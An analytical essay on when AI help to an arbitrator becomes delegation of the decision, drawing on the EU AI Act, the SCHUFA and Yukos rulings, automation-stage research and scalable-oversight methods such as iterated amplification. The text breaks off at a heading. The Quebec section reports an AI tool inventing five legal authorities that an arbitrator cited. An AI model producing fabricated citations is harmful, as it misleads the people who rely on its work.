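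*Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira on the EU AI Act and Arbitration* (2025) finds the extremes easy to classify, with proofreading exempt and core decision-making high-risk. Between them it identifies a "vast grey area" of research, drafting and summarising, which can shape how arbitrators interpret a case. The Commission's later draft settles part of that area by separating finding material from interpreting it. A system that reads the facts of a case, selects precedents and suggests how they apply is high-risk, while a search engine that retrieves judgments by keyword or area of law is not. A public database can summarise published judgments and remain exempt, but an AI summary that selects the key arguments from a hearing transcript might not be exempt.

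If an EU tribunal heard the care home's case, the draft would probably classify the six steps like this:

| What the AI system is intended to do | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the file for dated documents | Not high-risk | It retrieves material |
| 2. Put the documents in order | Not high-risk | It organises events without evaluating them |
| 3. Propose the questions to answer | Probably high-risk | It identifies the relevant legal issues from the facts |
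| 4. Recommend which refusal started the 90 days | High-risk | It interprets the facts and applies the clause |
| 5. Recommend whether the clause is valid | High-risk | It interprets the law |
| 6. Draft reasons from the arbitrator's outline | Probably high-risk | It does more than polish a finished text |

The chronology is one of the Commission's own examples of a system outside the category, as long as the AI doesn't analyse the material or draw conclusions from it. That condition matters here because the same two emails could be listed as "27 August: email about payment; 3 November: email about payment" or as "27 August: initial response; 3 November: final refusal." The second version is more helpful, but it largely answers step 4.

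A company also cannot avoid high-risk status by splitting a system into harmless parts. The Commission describes a tool for repetitive cases that extracts the facts of a claim, finds similar past decisions and suggests text for the ruling. A tool that only extracted the facts could be exempt as preparatory. But because the three functions work together and may influence the ruling, the Commission would assess them as one system. A product that performed all six steps of the deadline case would therefore be high-risk, including its document search.

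The test depends on what the provider intends the system to do, and the provider makes the initial assessment before selling it. How a judge later uses the system is not decisive. The test is therefore fairly easy to apply from documents, but high-risk status is weak evidence of what happened in a given case. An arbitrator could use a high-risk product only to check a conclusion they had already reached. Another could adopt whatever a general chatbot recommended, and the chatbot would not become high-risk under Annex III if its provider had never intended it for that kind of work.

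These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The rules for systems listed in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Providers that rely on an Article 6(3) exemption must still register their systems in an EU database, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says they will have to supply less information. The Commission's guidelines will not be binding, and the German Arbitration Institute (DIS) expected a final version by the end of 2026.

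The draft names arbitration institutions among the bodies whose AI could be high-risk. On 23 July, sixteen international arbitration institutions (2026), including the International Chamber of Commerce's court of arbitration and the London Court of International Arbitration, asked the Commission to change this. They said that they receive requests, help set up tribunals and manage costs, while the arbitrators decide the merits. In arbitration, they want the high-risk category to cover only AI used "by, or on behalf of" a tribunal in deciding a case, which would exclude AI that an institution uses for administration. The draft already excludes AI used to administer the courts.

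The proposal follows the Act's own distinction and seems sensible for scheduling or billing, but it should not exempt everything an institution does. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator drafts awards, and the words "on behalf of" would presumably cover it if someone used it in the EU. Helping to choose arbitrators is also harder to call administrative than invoicing, because the choice can affect the result.

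### When a credit score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. SCHUFA, a private German company that scores people's creditworthiness, argued in essence that a company supplying information for someone else's decision falls outside this rule.

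A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to reveal which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

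In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a borrower's score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court found that the article's three conditions were met. The word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was automated and counted as profiling. The effect on the borrower was significant because, according to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

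The CJEU rejected the view that scoring is only a preparatory act. On that view, only the bank would have made a decision, so the borrower could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA. The borrower could demand one from the bank, but the bank usually could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Under the CJEU's reading, scoring of this kind is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

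Under the ruling, whether SCHUFA's score is a decision depends on how its customers act on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the score qualified because of a factual finding about the banks. If the banks had routinely lent to people with low scores, the same calculation might not have counted as a decision.

The refusal rate is a reasonable but imperfect measure of reliance, because a loan officer who independently examined each applicant's debts might also refuse nearly everyone with a low score. To separate agreement from reliance, a regulator would want to know what the officer decides when the score is missing or wrong. The CJEU did not need that evidence because it accepted the German court's description of the banks as drawing strongly on the score.

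The measure also needs many decisions. A regulator can calculate a bank's refusal rate from its loan files, but an arbitrator might use AI in only one award. Article 22 would not protect the care home anyway, because a company has no personal data of its own. But the reasoning fits the disputed version of the deadline case. If the arbitrator would have adopted almost any plausible recommendation on steps 4 and 5, calling those recommendations preparatory would be misleading.

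### How the two tests disagree

Two banks might use the same credit-scoring system differently. One nearly always refuses applicants with low scores. At the other, a loan officer interviews the applicant, studies their accounts and often lends despite a low score. The system is high-risk under the AI Act at both banks, because Annex III lists scoring people's creditworthiness and such scoring is profiling. Under SCHUFA, calculating the score is a decision at the first bank but probably not at the second.

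The AI Act may also exempt software that Article 22 of the GDPR might cover. The Commission would exempt software that flags incomplete forms so that officials can return them to the applicants. If the officials at one visa office refused every flagged application instead, the software's intended purpose would still be procedural, so its status under the AI Act would not change. But a flag would then determine the result as surely as a low credit score did in SCHUFA. A court would have to extend the CJEU's reasoning to cover this case, because SCHUFA was a separate company that did profiling. The text of Article 22 allows this, because it covers automated processing "including profiling", not just profiling.

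The AI Act's test relies on a system's stated purpose because the Act regulates products, and providers need to know their duties before anyone uses the system. The GDPR protects the person affected by a decision, who gains little from a stated purpose that everyone ignores. The AI Act's test is easier to check in advance, but the SCHUFA test comes closer to what parties to an arbitration complain about when they say a recommendation settled their case.

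### The assistant in the Yukos case

Courts dealt with delegation by arbitrators before generative AI. Losing parties sometimes complain that a tribunal's secretary or assistant, usually a younger lawyer, acted as an extra arbitrator. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, in the largest awards in the history of international arbitration. Russia made this complaint in the litigation that followed, in which it asked the Dutch courts to set the awards aside.

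Russia argued, among other things, that the tribunal's assistant, Martin Valasek, had written much of the awards. The chairman had told the parties in 2005 that Valasek would provide administrative help and handle communication, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Challenge of the Yukos Award*. Russia's evidence, as described in Puertas and Álvarez's *The Yukos Appeal Decision on the Role of Arbitral Tribunal's Secretaries*, was that Valasek billed 2,625 hours in the later phase of the case, while the arbitrators averaged 1,661 each. Russia argued that administrative work could not account for the difference, because two secretaries had billed another 5,232 hours for it.

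Russia also hired two linguists, who used software to compare the awards with earlier writings by Valasek and the three arbitrators. Both considered it more than 95% certain that Valasek had written a large share of the chapters on preliminary objections, liability and damages. One put that share at 60–70% or more, and the other at 41% or more. The gap between the estimates suggests the method was not very precise, but even the lower estimate would mean that the assistant wrote a substantial part of the tribunal's reasoning.

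Without deciding which linguist was right, the Hague Court of Appeal assumed in its 2020 judgment that Valasek had contributed significantly to those chapters, and it still rejected Russia's complaint. It reasoned that an expert in writing style can tell who probably wrote a text, but not whether that person wrote it on their own authority or on the instructions and under the responsibility of someone else.

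Russia had suggested that an assistant might be allowed to write memoranda summarising the facts and the law, but not the decisive parts of an award. The court rejected this distinction too, because arbitrators can copy a memorandum without thinking or examine a draft award line by line. The deciding question was whether the arbitrators had checked the text for correctness and completeness and taken responsibility for it, and Russia had not argued that they accepted Valasek's drafts indiscriminately. The court would have considered the breach serious if the tribunal had delegated to Valasek either substantive decisions or final responsibility for parts of the awards.

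The other evidence did not persuade the court either. It thought that organising the arguments in a case of this size could easily take thousands of hours. The institution that administered the case had refused to describe Valasek's work even roughly, saying that the tribunal's deliberations were confidential, and the court did not treat this refusal as an admission. The court found that the tribunal should have told the parties more about Valasek's role, but it did not find that this failure justified setting the awards aside.

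In November 2021 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) rejected Russia's complaint about the assistant without giving reasons, as Dutch law allows. It quashed the appeal judgment on a different point, alleged fraud in the arbitration, and sent that point to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. The ruling on the tribunal's mandate was final, according to the court's summary, *Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal's Judgement in arbitration case Yukos* (2021). The Amsterdam court later also rejected Russia's case, according to RFE/RL's *Dutch Court Rejects Russia's Appeal Against Order To Pay Over $50 Billion*.

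The Dutch approach is partly sensible, because a person can write down someone else's decision. Rodríguez relies on the same idea when permitting AI to draft an award from an arbitrator's outline. But proving who made the decision is difficult. Puertas and Álvarez generally approve of the judgment, but note that some may think it requires evidence that the losing party can hardly obtain. Only the tribunal knew what instructions it gave Valasek, and the confidentiality of deliberations protected them.

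In *P v Q* (2017), an English case that Puertas and Álvarez cite, the judge went further and held that an arbitrator may ask a secretary for views on the substance of a decision without giving up the duty to decide, especially if the arbitrator is an experienced judge used to reaching independent conclusions. On that reasoning, the arbitrator in the disputed version of the deadline case might not have given up that duty by reading the AI's recommendations on steps 4 and 5. But the judge relied partly on an assumption about how experienced judges treat suggestions from junior lawyers, which may not hold for confident, well-written suggestions from AI.

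Some arbitration specialists would set the limit earlier. Puertas and Álvarez mention a proposed standard that would bar secretaries from drafting any substantive part of an award. They also cite a Spanish code of practice that prohibits secretaries from evaluating the parties' positions. A rule against evaluation would cover steps 4 and 5 even if the arbitrator wrote the entire award.

### Invented authorities in Quebec

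The care home in the real deadline case, Centre de Santé Osman, claimed an estimated C$1,225,000. The arbitrator heard half a day of argument in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late. The home and its association then asked the Quebec Superior Court to set the award aside. They argued that the notice clause was contrary to public policy and that the arbitrator had handed part of the decision to a generative AI tool.

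The public policy argument failed because a Quebec court cannot annul an award for an error of law, and the Court of Appeal had in any case accepted a similar clause. The award could therefore be annulled only if there was a flaw in how the arbitrator reached it, which made the argument about AI decisive.

The arbitrator had relied on five legal authorities, and the judge found that none of them existed. One was an article attributed to a legal scholar. Three were court decisions with plausible names and citations, but each citation led to an unrelated case. The fifth was an arbitral award that supposedly recognised a contractual 30-day limit. The closest real match was a labour tribunal's decision about a 30-day limit set by the Labour Code, not by a contract. The arbitrator's own award mentioned other cases only when summarising the parties' arguments.

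The health authority objected that nobody had offered expert evidence that AI was involved or that the cited authorities were fictitious. The judge replied that civil cases need proof only on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. The claimants had also shown where the citations led, which was much easier to prove than anything Russia had to show about its tribunal's private instructions.

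The judge gave several reasons why arbitrators must not delegate their decisions. The parties have a right to the arbitrator they chose, and that arbitrator must keep deliberations confidential and may not discuss the matter with outsiders after the hearing. Writing the reasons also tests the decision, because a judge who tries to justify a first impression often discovers that it was wrong.

That last reason is in tension with the Yukos ruling, where the Hague court treated drafting as separate from deciding. It also weakens the case for letting AI write up a bare outline, since an arbitrator who had to write the reasons personally might find that they do not work.

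Still, the Quebec judge accepted that arbitrators may use research assistants, clerks, help with translation and citations, and notes the lawyers have prepared. The judge also found nothing inherently wrong with a reliable AI tool. But whoever helps must not take control of the reasons, and the arbitrator must remain responsible for drafting. The health authority cited Canadian cases in which courts had upheld immigration decisions made with an in-house program called Chinook. The judge distinguished them because the evidence there showed that an officer, not the software, had made the decision. Chinook displayed information from case files in a more convenient form and did not use AI.

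The judge concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome", because every cited authority was fictitious. The judge set aside the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. This appears to be the first time a state court has annulled an AI-drafted award, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*.

### Delegation or failure to check

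The judge made two separate findings, delegation and failure to check. An arbitrator delegates a decision by letting someone or something else reach it, and fails to check by accepting material without finding out whether it is true. Either can happen without the other, and the invented authorities are much stronger evidence of a failure to check than of delegation.

The judgment includes no statement from the arbitrator about how the award was written, so the finding of delegation is based on the award's text. Two different processes could have produced the same text, including its five invented sources. The arbitrator could have read the parties' arguments, concluded that the clause was valid, written out the reasons and then asked an AI tool to add supporting authorities. Or the arbitrator could have asked the tool whether the clause was valid and adopted its answer, reasons and citations.

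If the first history were true, the arbitrator would have used AI for help with citations, which the judge lists as permitted. The arbitrator would have been careless, and the parties would have good reason to complain. But the answers at steps 4 and 5 would still be the arbitrator's own, so it would be odd to call this delegating the decision.

The use of invented cases is some evidence that the arbitrator had not researched the law before writing. Lawyers who have researched a question usually have at least one real authority to cite, and the Court of Appeal's ruling on the 120-day notice clause directly supported the arbitrator's result. An arbitrator who had found that ruling would have had little reason to use invented cases instead.

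But it does not show that the AI reached the conclusion. The award also relied on freedom of contract and the need for quick, predictable procedures in collective agreements. An arbitrator could have taken these ideas from the parties' submissions or from experience, decided on that basis and looked for authorities afterwards, which is a poor way to decide a legal question but one that people used long before AI.

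The judge's reasons for treating the breach as serious also fit a failure to check better than they fit delegation. The judge wrote that a party could reasonably believe a closer look at the decisions would have made the arbitrator reconsider. That would be equally true if the arbitrator had reasoned alone and added the citations at the end, or if a human clerk had invented them.

The Quebec and Yukos rulings had different outcomes, but in both cases the evidence bore mainly on whether the arbitrators had reviewed the work, not on who had first reached the conclusion. In The Hague, Russia had plenty of evidence about who wrote the text but had not shown that the arbitrators accepted drafts without checking them. In Quebec, the claimants had no direct evidence about who wrote the text, but the fictitious citations showed that nobody had checked the legal basis of the award. The Quebec award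 might well have failed the Dutch test too.

The Quebec judge also allowed that an award that cites false references, or whose author used AI as a drafting tool, might stand if the use was minimal or concerned a less important issue. A court would have to weigh the kind of breach, the damage to the integrity of the process and the effect on the award. If the arbitrator had cited real cases on the notice clause and one invented case on costs, the award might have stood. This exception is reasonable for parties who care about the result, but it again depends on how much an error mattered rather than on who did the reasoning.

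If an AI tool had cited the Court of Appeal's ruling and four other real cases, there would have been no basis for the inference that led to this award being overturned, even if the arbitrator had adopted the tool's answers on steps 4 and 5 without considering them.

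## Dividing a decision into stages, from gathering information to choosing

Decades before the AI Act exempted preparatory systems, engineers were separating the preparation of a decision from the decision because they needed to know how much of a pilot's or plant operator's work to hand to a machine. Their way of dividing a task is useful here because there are experiments on how people perform when different parts of the task are automated.

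### Four stages with levels inside them

The idea goes back to work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the operator gets no help from the computer. Higher up, the computer offers a selection of options, and higher still it picks one and acts unless the operator vetoes it. At the highest level, it decides and acts alone.

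A single scale doesn't show which part of the work the computer has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided the work into four stages and allowed for different levels within each. In a hospital, the stages might look like this:

- **Acquiring information:** the system alerts a doctor to abnormal symptoms.
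- **Analysing information:** it combines the symptoms into a diagnosis.
- **Selecting a decision:** it recommends a treatment.
- **Carrying out the decision:** it runs the pump that delivers the drug.

The level of automation can vary from stage to stage. A computer could diagnose a patient alone and leave the treatment entirely to the doctor, or the doctor could diagnose the patient and the computer could choose the treatment. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far.

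The 90-day deadline case fits the model as follows:

| Stage | Part of the case | Low level of automation | High level of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Step 1 | AI highlights dates in letters that the arbitrator opens | AI picks out the relevant letters and hides the rest |
| Analysing information | Steps 2 and 3, and arguably 4 and 5 | AI puts the letters in date order | AI concludes that the clock started on 27 August |
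| Selecting a decision | The conclusion in step 6 | AI lists the possible outcomes | AI chooses to dismiss the claim |
| Carrying out the decision | The writing in step 6 | AI formats the arbitrator's text | AI writes the award and sends it |

Steps 4 and 5 are hard to place. Each involves a choice between two answers, so they could belong to the stage of selecting a decision. But a diagnosis counts as analysis in the hospital example, and working out which refusal started the clock is a kind of diagnosis, because it establishes what happened before anyone decides what to do about it. On that reading, both steps come before selecting a decision.

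### What happens when the automation fails

A 2014 meta-analysis, co-written by one of the creators of the four-stage model, combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant automating a later stage, more stages, or the same stage at a higher level. The tasks came from fields such as process control and aviation.

Few of the original experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of +1 means the result always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

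| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, people therefore performed better while it worked and worse when it stopped working. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. The results for workload and awareness were less consistent. For example, five experiments found that awareness fell as automation increased, but four found no effect and two found that it improved.

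The researchers then looked for anything that made the trade-off worse. Training, expertise and the number of simultaneous tasks made no visible difference, but the stage of the decision being automated did. In six experiments, the less automated system only analysed information, while the more automated one also selected a decision. In that group, the correlation between automation and routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The researchers think that people who choose an action themselves keep a better grasp of the situation, which helps them when they have to take over.

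This is the closest thing to an empirical boundary between helping with a decision and taking it over, because crossing a particular point in the structure of the task was associated with a measurable change in how well people coped without the machine. Stefer and Fricke's lists and the AI Act's exemptions rest instead on views about what arbitrators and judges owe the parties.

However, the boundary is based on very little data. Judging by the study-by-study results, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the figure of −0.90 is the average of two numbers. The researchers also chose this comparison after seeing the overall results. Even below the boundary, each increase in automation seemed to carry some extra risk, and the risk grew faster once the machine began selecting decisions.

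The experiments also differ greatly from arbitration. They date from 1990 to the early 2010s, before large language models, and in all but four of them the participants were students, usually working on simulated control tasks. In the breakdown tests the automation stopped, so the operator knew to take over. An AI that counts 90 days from the wrong refusal still gives a fluent answer, so the arbitrator has to notice the error without that signal.

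Specialists disagree about how well the model works even in control rooms. The engineer David Kaber, whose own experiments are among the 18, questioned how useful it is to designers. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of his criticism and suggested that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Wickens replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

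There doesn't appear to be a similar test of the boundary with current language models. The closest recent experiment is in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, by Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), who simulated an AI system so that they could control when it was wrong. Under time pressure, 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other clinicians decided whether to give each of 12 simulated injured children a blood transfusion and whether to call for neurosurgery. In some cases they had no AI support. In others a display summarised the findings as they came in, and in the rest it also showed a risk score and a recommendation at the end.

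The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with both an AI summary and a recommendation as with no AI. The summary alone brought no significant improvement. But the two kinds of AI support didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that adding the recommendation improved decisions.

The recommendations were wrong for a quarter of the decisions but did surprisingly little harm. Clinicians gave a wrong answer 34 times after seeing a wrong recommendation, but in 26 of those cases they had already chosen that answer before the recommendation appeared. Most had made up their minds while still hearing about the patient. A recommendation shown at the end of a case has less opportunity to mislead than one shown from the start.

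These results are compatible with the lumberjack effect, because the older experiments also found that more automation improved routine performance. The harm appeared when the automation became unavailable, and Mastrianni and colleagues didn't test how the clinicians would manage after losing the display.

### Whether people and AI decide better together

If people and AI have different strengths, the two together might do better than either one alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this with 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis expresses differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A *g* of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium.

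On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

The combination did worse than the better performer when people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), but better when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain for creating could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between creating and deciding was statistically significant.

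The results also depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. One experiment in the meta-analysis used the same design for several tasks, each with an AI system that was 73% accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with AI, so the AI alone would have done better. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

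Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the division of work may explain the poor results in decision tasks. In most of these experiments, the AI and the person each made a complete decision, and the person then made the final choice. The disputed version of the deadline case is similar, except that the arbitrator may never form a separate view. The results might have been better, they suggest, if the AI had done only the parts at which it was clearly stronger. Only three of the experiments assigned separate sub-tasks to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but with so few results the true effect could easily be zero.

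Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. Experiments that divided the labour, for instance by giving the person and the AI different sub-tasks, tended to show better results on both measures.

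This finding is encouraging for anyone dividing a decision into stages, but it is only a correlation. Experiments that divided the work may also have used different tasks or more skilled participants, and the analysis didn't correct for the number of features it tested. The experiments also may not have divided the work between analysing and selecting. Since the update covers only peer-reviewed experiments, most of them must have used models older than today's best.

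Averages also hide arrangements that work. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI systems were more accurate than either doctors or AI alone, because the two make different mistakes that tend to cancel out. The doctors and the AI both went through the four stages as far as a diagnosis, and pooling their diagnoses produced the gain in accuracy.

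Both meta-analyses measure performance, so neither shows who did the reasoning. In the deadline case, choosing between the two refusals is a decision task and writing the award is a creation task. The findings don't establish that AI should write the award, since the parties might care more about their arbitrator's reasons than about better prose. They also don't establish that an AI that outperforms the arbitrator should decide alone. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that where law or ethics rules out full automation, it makes sense to compare a person with AI to the same person without it.

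### Evidence without a recommendation

If the danger lies in letting AI choose, one answer is to build systems that stop before that stage. Miller (2023) proposes this approach, called "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* and explains it with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you have in mind and offers evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

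Most decision-support systems resemble Bluster. Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option, and that the accompanying explanation mostly serves to persuade them to accept it. The explanation rarely includes evidence against the system's choice or for an alternative. Yet good decision-makers seem to look for contrary evidence. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best performers jumped to a conclusion and then tried to disprove it. Those who kept an open mind did little better than those who fixated on their first idea.

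Miller sketches a system for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the system shows that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can look at the evidence for and against the other diagnoses in the same way before choosing. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin cancer.

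In the deadline case, the arbitrator might ask about the August refusal. The AI could reply that the authority had clearly declined to pay by then, but the two sides met afterwards and the authority treated its November refusal as final. The arbitrator could ask the same about November and then decide. In a variant from *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), the AI shows only the evidence against the answer the user prefers. This is close to asking for counterarguments, which Aceris Law thinks may count as assistance.

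Miller recommends evaluative AI for decisions that are infrequent and fairly important, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. Arbitration fits that description well. Miller admits that people who ignore recommendations might also ignore evidence, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting an answer. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a case study in a clinic, also notes that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

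*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with 302 members of the public, who judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. All participants saw facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but wasn't told the prediction or which price the evidence supported. A third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction. The AI was wrong about half of the houses.

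| Group | Matched the AI when it was wrong | Differed from the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction only | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for and against every price | 53% | 24% |

The evaluative group agreed with the AI when it was wrong much less often than the group that saw predictions, and disagreed with it when it was right only slightly more often. Its members were also a little better at being confident when right and doubtful when wrong. All three groups took about 18 minutes, so the extra evidence didn't slow people down. The participants were laypeople guessing house prices, and experts may use evidence differently.

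Even so, the evaluative group matched the AI's wrong predictions 53% of the time without seeing them, when random guessing would have produced 33%. The way the system calculates evidence helps to explain this. The weight of evidence that a feature provides for an option is:

*weight = log (probability of the feature if the option is true ÷ probability of the feature if it is false)*

Suppose that 60% of high-priced houses are new, but only 20% of other houses are. High-priced houses are then three times as likely as others to be new, so newness has a weight of log 3, about 1.1, in favour of "high". A negative weight counts against an option. The AI adds up the weights for each price band and predicts the band with the highest total, which works here because the three bands were equally common in its data. Anyone who added up the same weights would get the AI's hidden prediction.

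For one house, the evidence for "medium" was entirely positive and the evidence for "high" was strongly negative. When Le and colleagues repeated the task with a smaller sample and asked people to explain their answers, everyone in the evaluative group chose "medium", although the correct answer was "high". Nobody had recommended "medium" to them, but the analysis gave them little reason to choose anything else.

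### Analyses that leave only one choice

The distinction between analysing and selecting is most useful when the analysis leaves a real choice. A doctor who learns that a patient has pneumonia still has to decide on a treatment, and might reasonably choose differently for a frail patient. In the deadline case, once an AI has found that the clause is valid and the August refusal is decisive, the arbitrator has only arithmetic left to do. A rule that barred AI from selecting the decision would still allow this, even though the arbitrator would have only one outcome to select.

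Leaving out the recommendation helps, but how much will vary. In the experiment by Le and colleagues, people who saw the AI's prediction agreed with it about 78% of the time across all 12 houses, while people who saw only the evidence for and against each price agreed with it about 64% of the time. Some of that agreement would have occurred anyway, because the facts about a house often supported the price the AI predicted. One could test whether an analysis has in effect made the choice by showing it to people who haven't seen the file and asking which option the AI favours. If nearly all of them can tell, hiding the recommendation achieves very little.

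AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make the stages harder to see. An agent given the case file and told to draft an award could search the letters, settle on a starting date, choose the outcome and write the reasons in a single run. The arbitrator would see its work only after all four stages. The stages might also happen out of order. If the agent settled on August early and stopped searching, its choice of date would have determined what information it gathered.

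But designers can keep the stages apart. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, AI agents carried out nearly all of the work in separate stages. One agent screened the abstracts of 15,495 papers, and another read the promising ones in full and extracted the numbers. A shared table recorded each decision and the reason for it. An auditing agent running on a different company's model then rechecked a sample of 30 papers at each step. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations and sample sizes.

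A record like this lets people intervene but doesn't ensure that they will. In this project, the agents decided which studies to include and what those studies had found, while the researchers checked small samples. Separate stages also don't stop an early mistake from spreading. If the screening agent wrongly rejects a paper, the later agents never see it.

An arbitrator could use the same kind of design and keep more of the work. One run would find the letters, list them by date, quoting their wording, and stop. The arbitrator would do steps 3, 4 and 5 before starting a second run to draft the award. The first run has to stop that early because an AI that completed the whole analysis stage could answer both questions the claim depends on.

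## Breaking a question into parts so that people can supervise AI

The stage model divides every decision into the same stages, whereas researchers working on scalable oversight divide a question by its content, into sub-questions small enough for a person to answer or check. We can then ask more precisely who did the reasoning: who chose the sub-questions, who answered them and who combined the answers.

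### A person consulting copies of themselves

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the purest form of the idea in 2016. A man called Hugh has to answer a question and can consult a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

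If Hugh were the arbitrator in the 90-day deadline case, he could ask one copy which refusal started the clock and another whether the clause is valid. The second copy might ask a third whether the clause shortens a limitation period. Hugh would then combine the answers. Hugh or a copy of him does all three jobs, so every judgement in the tree is one that Hugh would make. Christiano offered HCH, which nobody can build, as a precise way to define what a person would conclude on reflection.

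Iterated amplification is a method of training an AI system to approximate such a tree. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set it out for a person, H, and an AI system, X:

1. H receives a question and picks a sub-question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the sub-question. H and X repeat these two steps a fixed number of times.
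3. H uses the sub-answers to answer the original question.
4. X trains on the question and H's final answer, so that it can later answer similar questions directly.

X starts by answering at random, so H works almost alone. X then learns the simple answers that H can give unaided. H uses those to build slightly better answers, and X learns these too. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes explained the link to HCH. One model learns to imitate a person doing small tasks, and the next learns to imitate a person who can pass small tasks to the first model. Repeating this should give a single model that imitates a very large tree.

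To save H's time, Christiano and colleagues train another model to imitate how H picks sub-questions and combines answers. This model then stands in for H when producing X's training examples. They add that once X is very sophisticated, people might hand over the choice of sub-questions too. But they explain that the method still needs a human because nothing else defines a good answer. The definition is implicit in how H combines the sub-answers, which usually requires value judgements as well as facts.

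Training also discards the tree of sub-questions after using it to produce examples, and X may reach its answers by a completely different route. Anyone who examined X's answer to a new question would have no sub-questions to check.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program took the place of H. X learned almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while the other system needed tens of millions of answers. They acknowledge that these experiments give no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real questions.

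Jan Leike and colleagues proposed a related method, recursive reward modelling, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). It splits up the task of evaluating a piece of work, but not the task of producing it. One AI system produces the work, and a person judges it with help from AI systems that have already learned narrower tasks. If an AI had written the award in the deadline case, one helper might compare the award's dates with those in the letters, and another might list the arguments it had ignored. The method relies on the assumption that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The method may be enough for supervision, but AI would still have made every decision in the award before the parties' arbitrator looked at it.

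### Two early experiments

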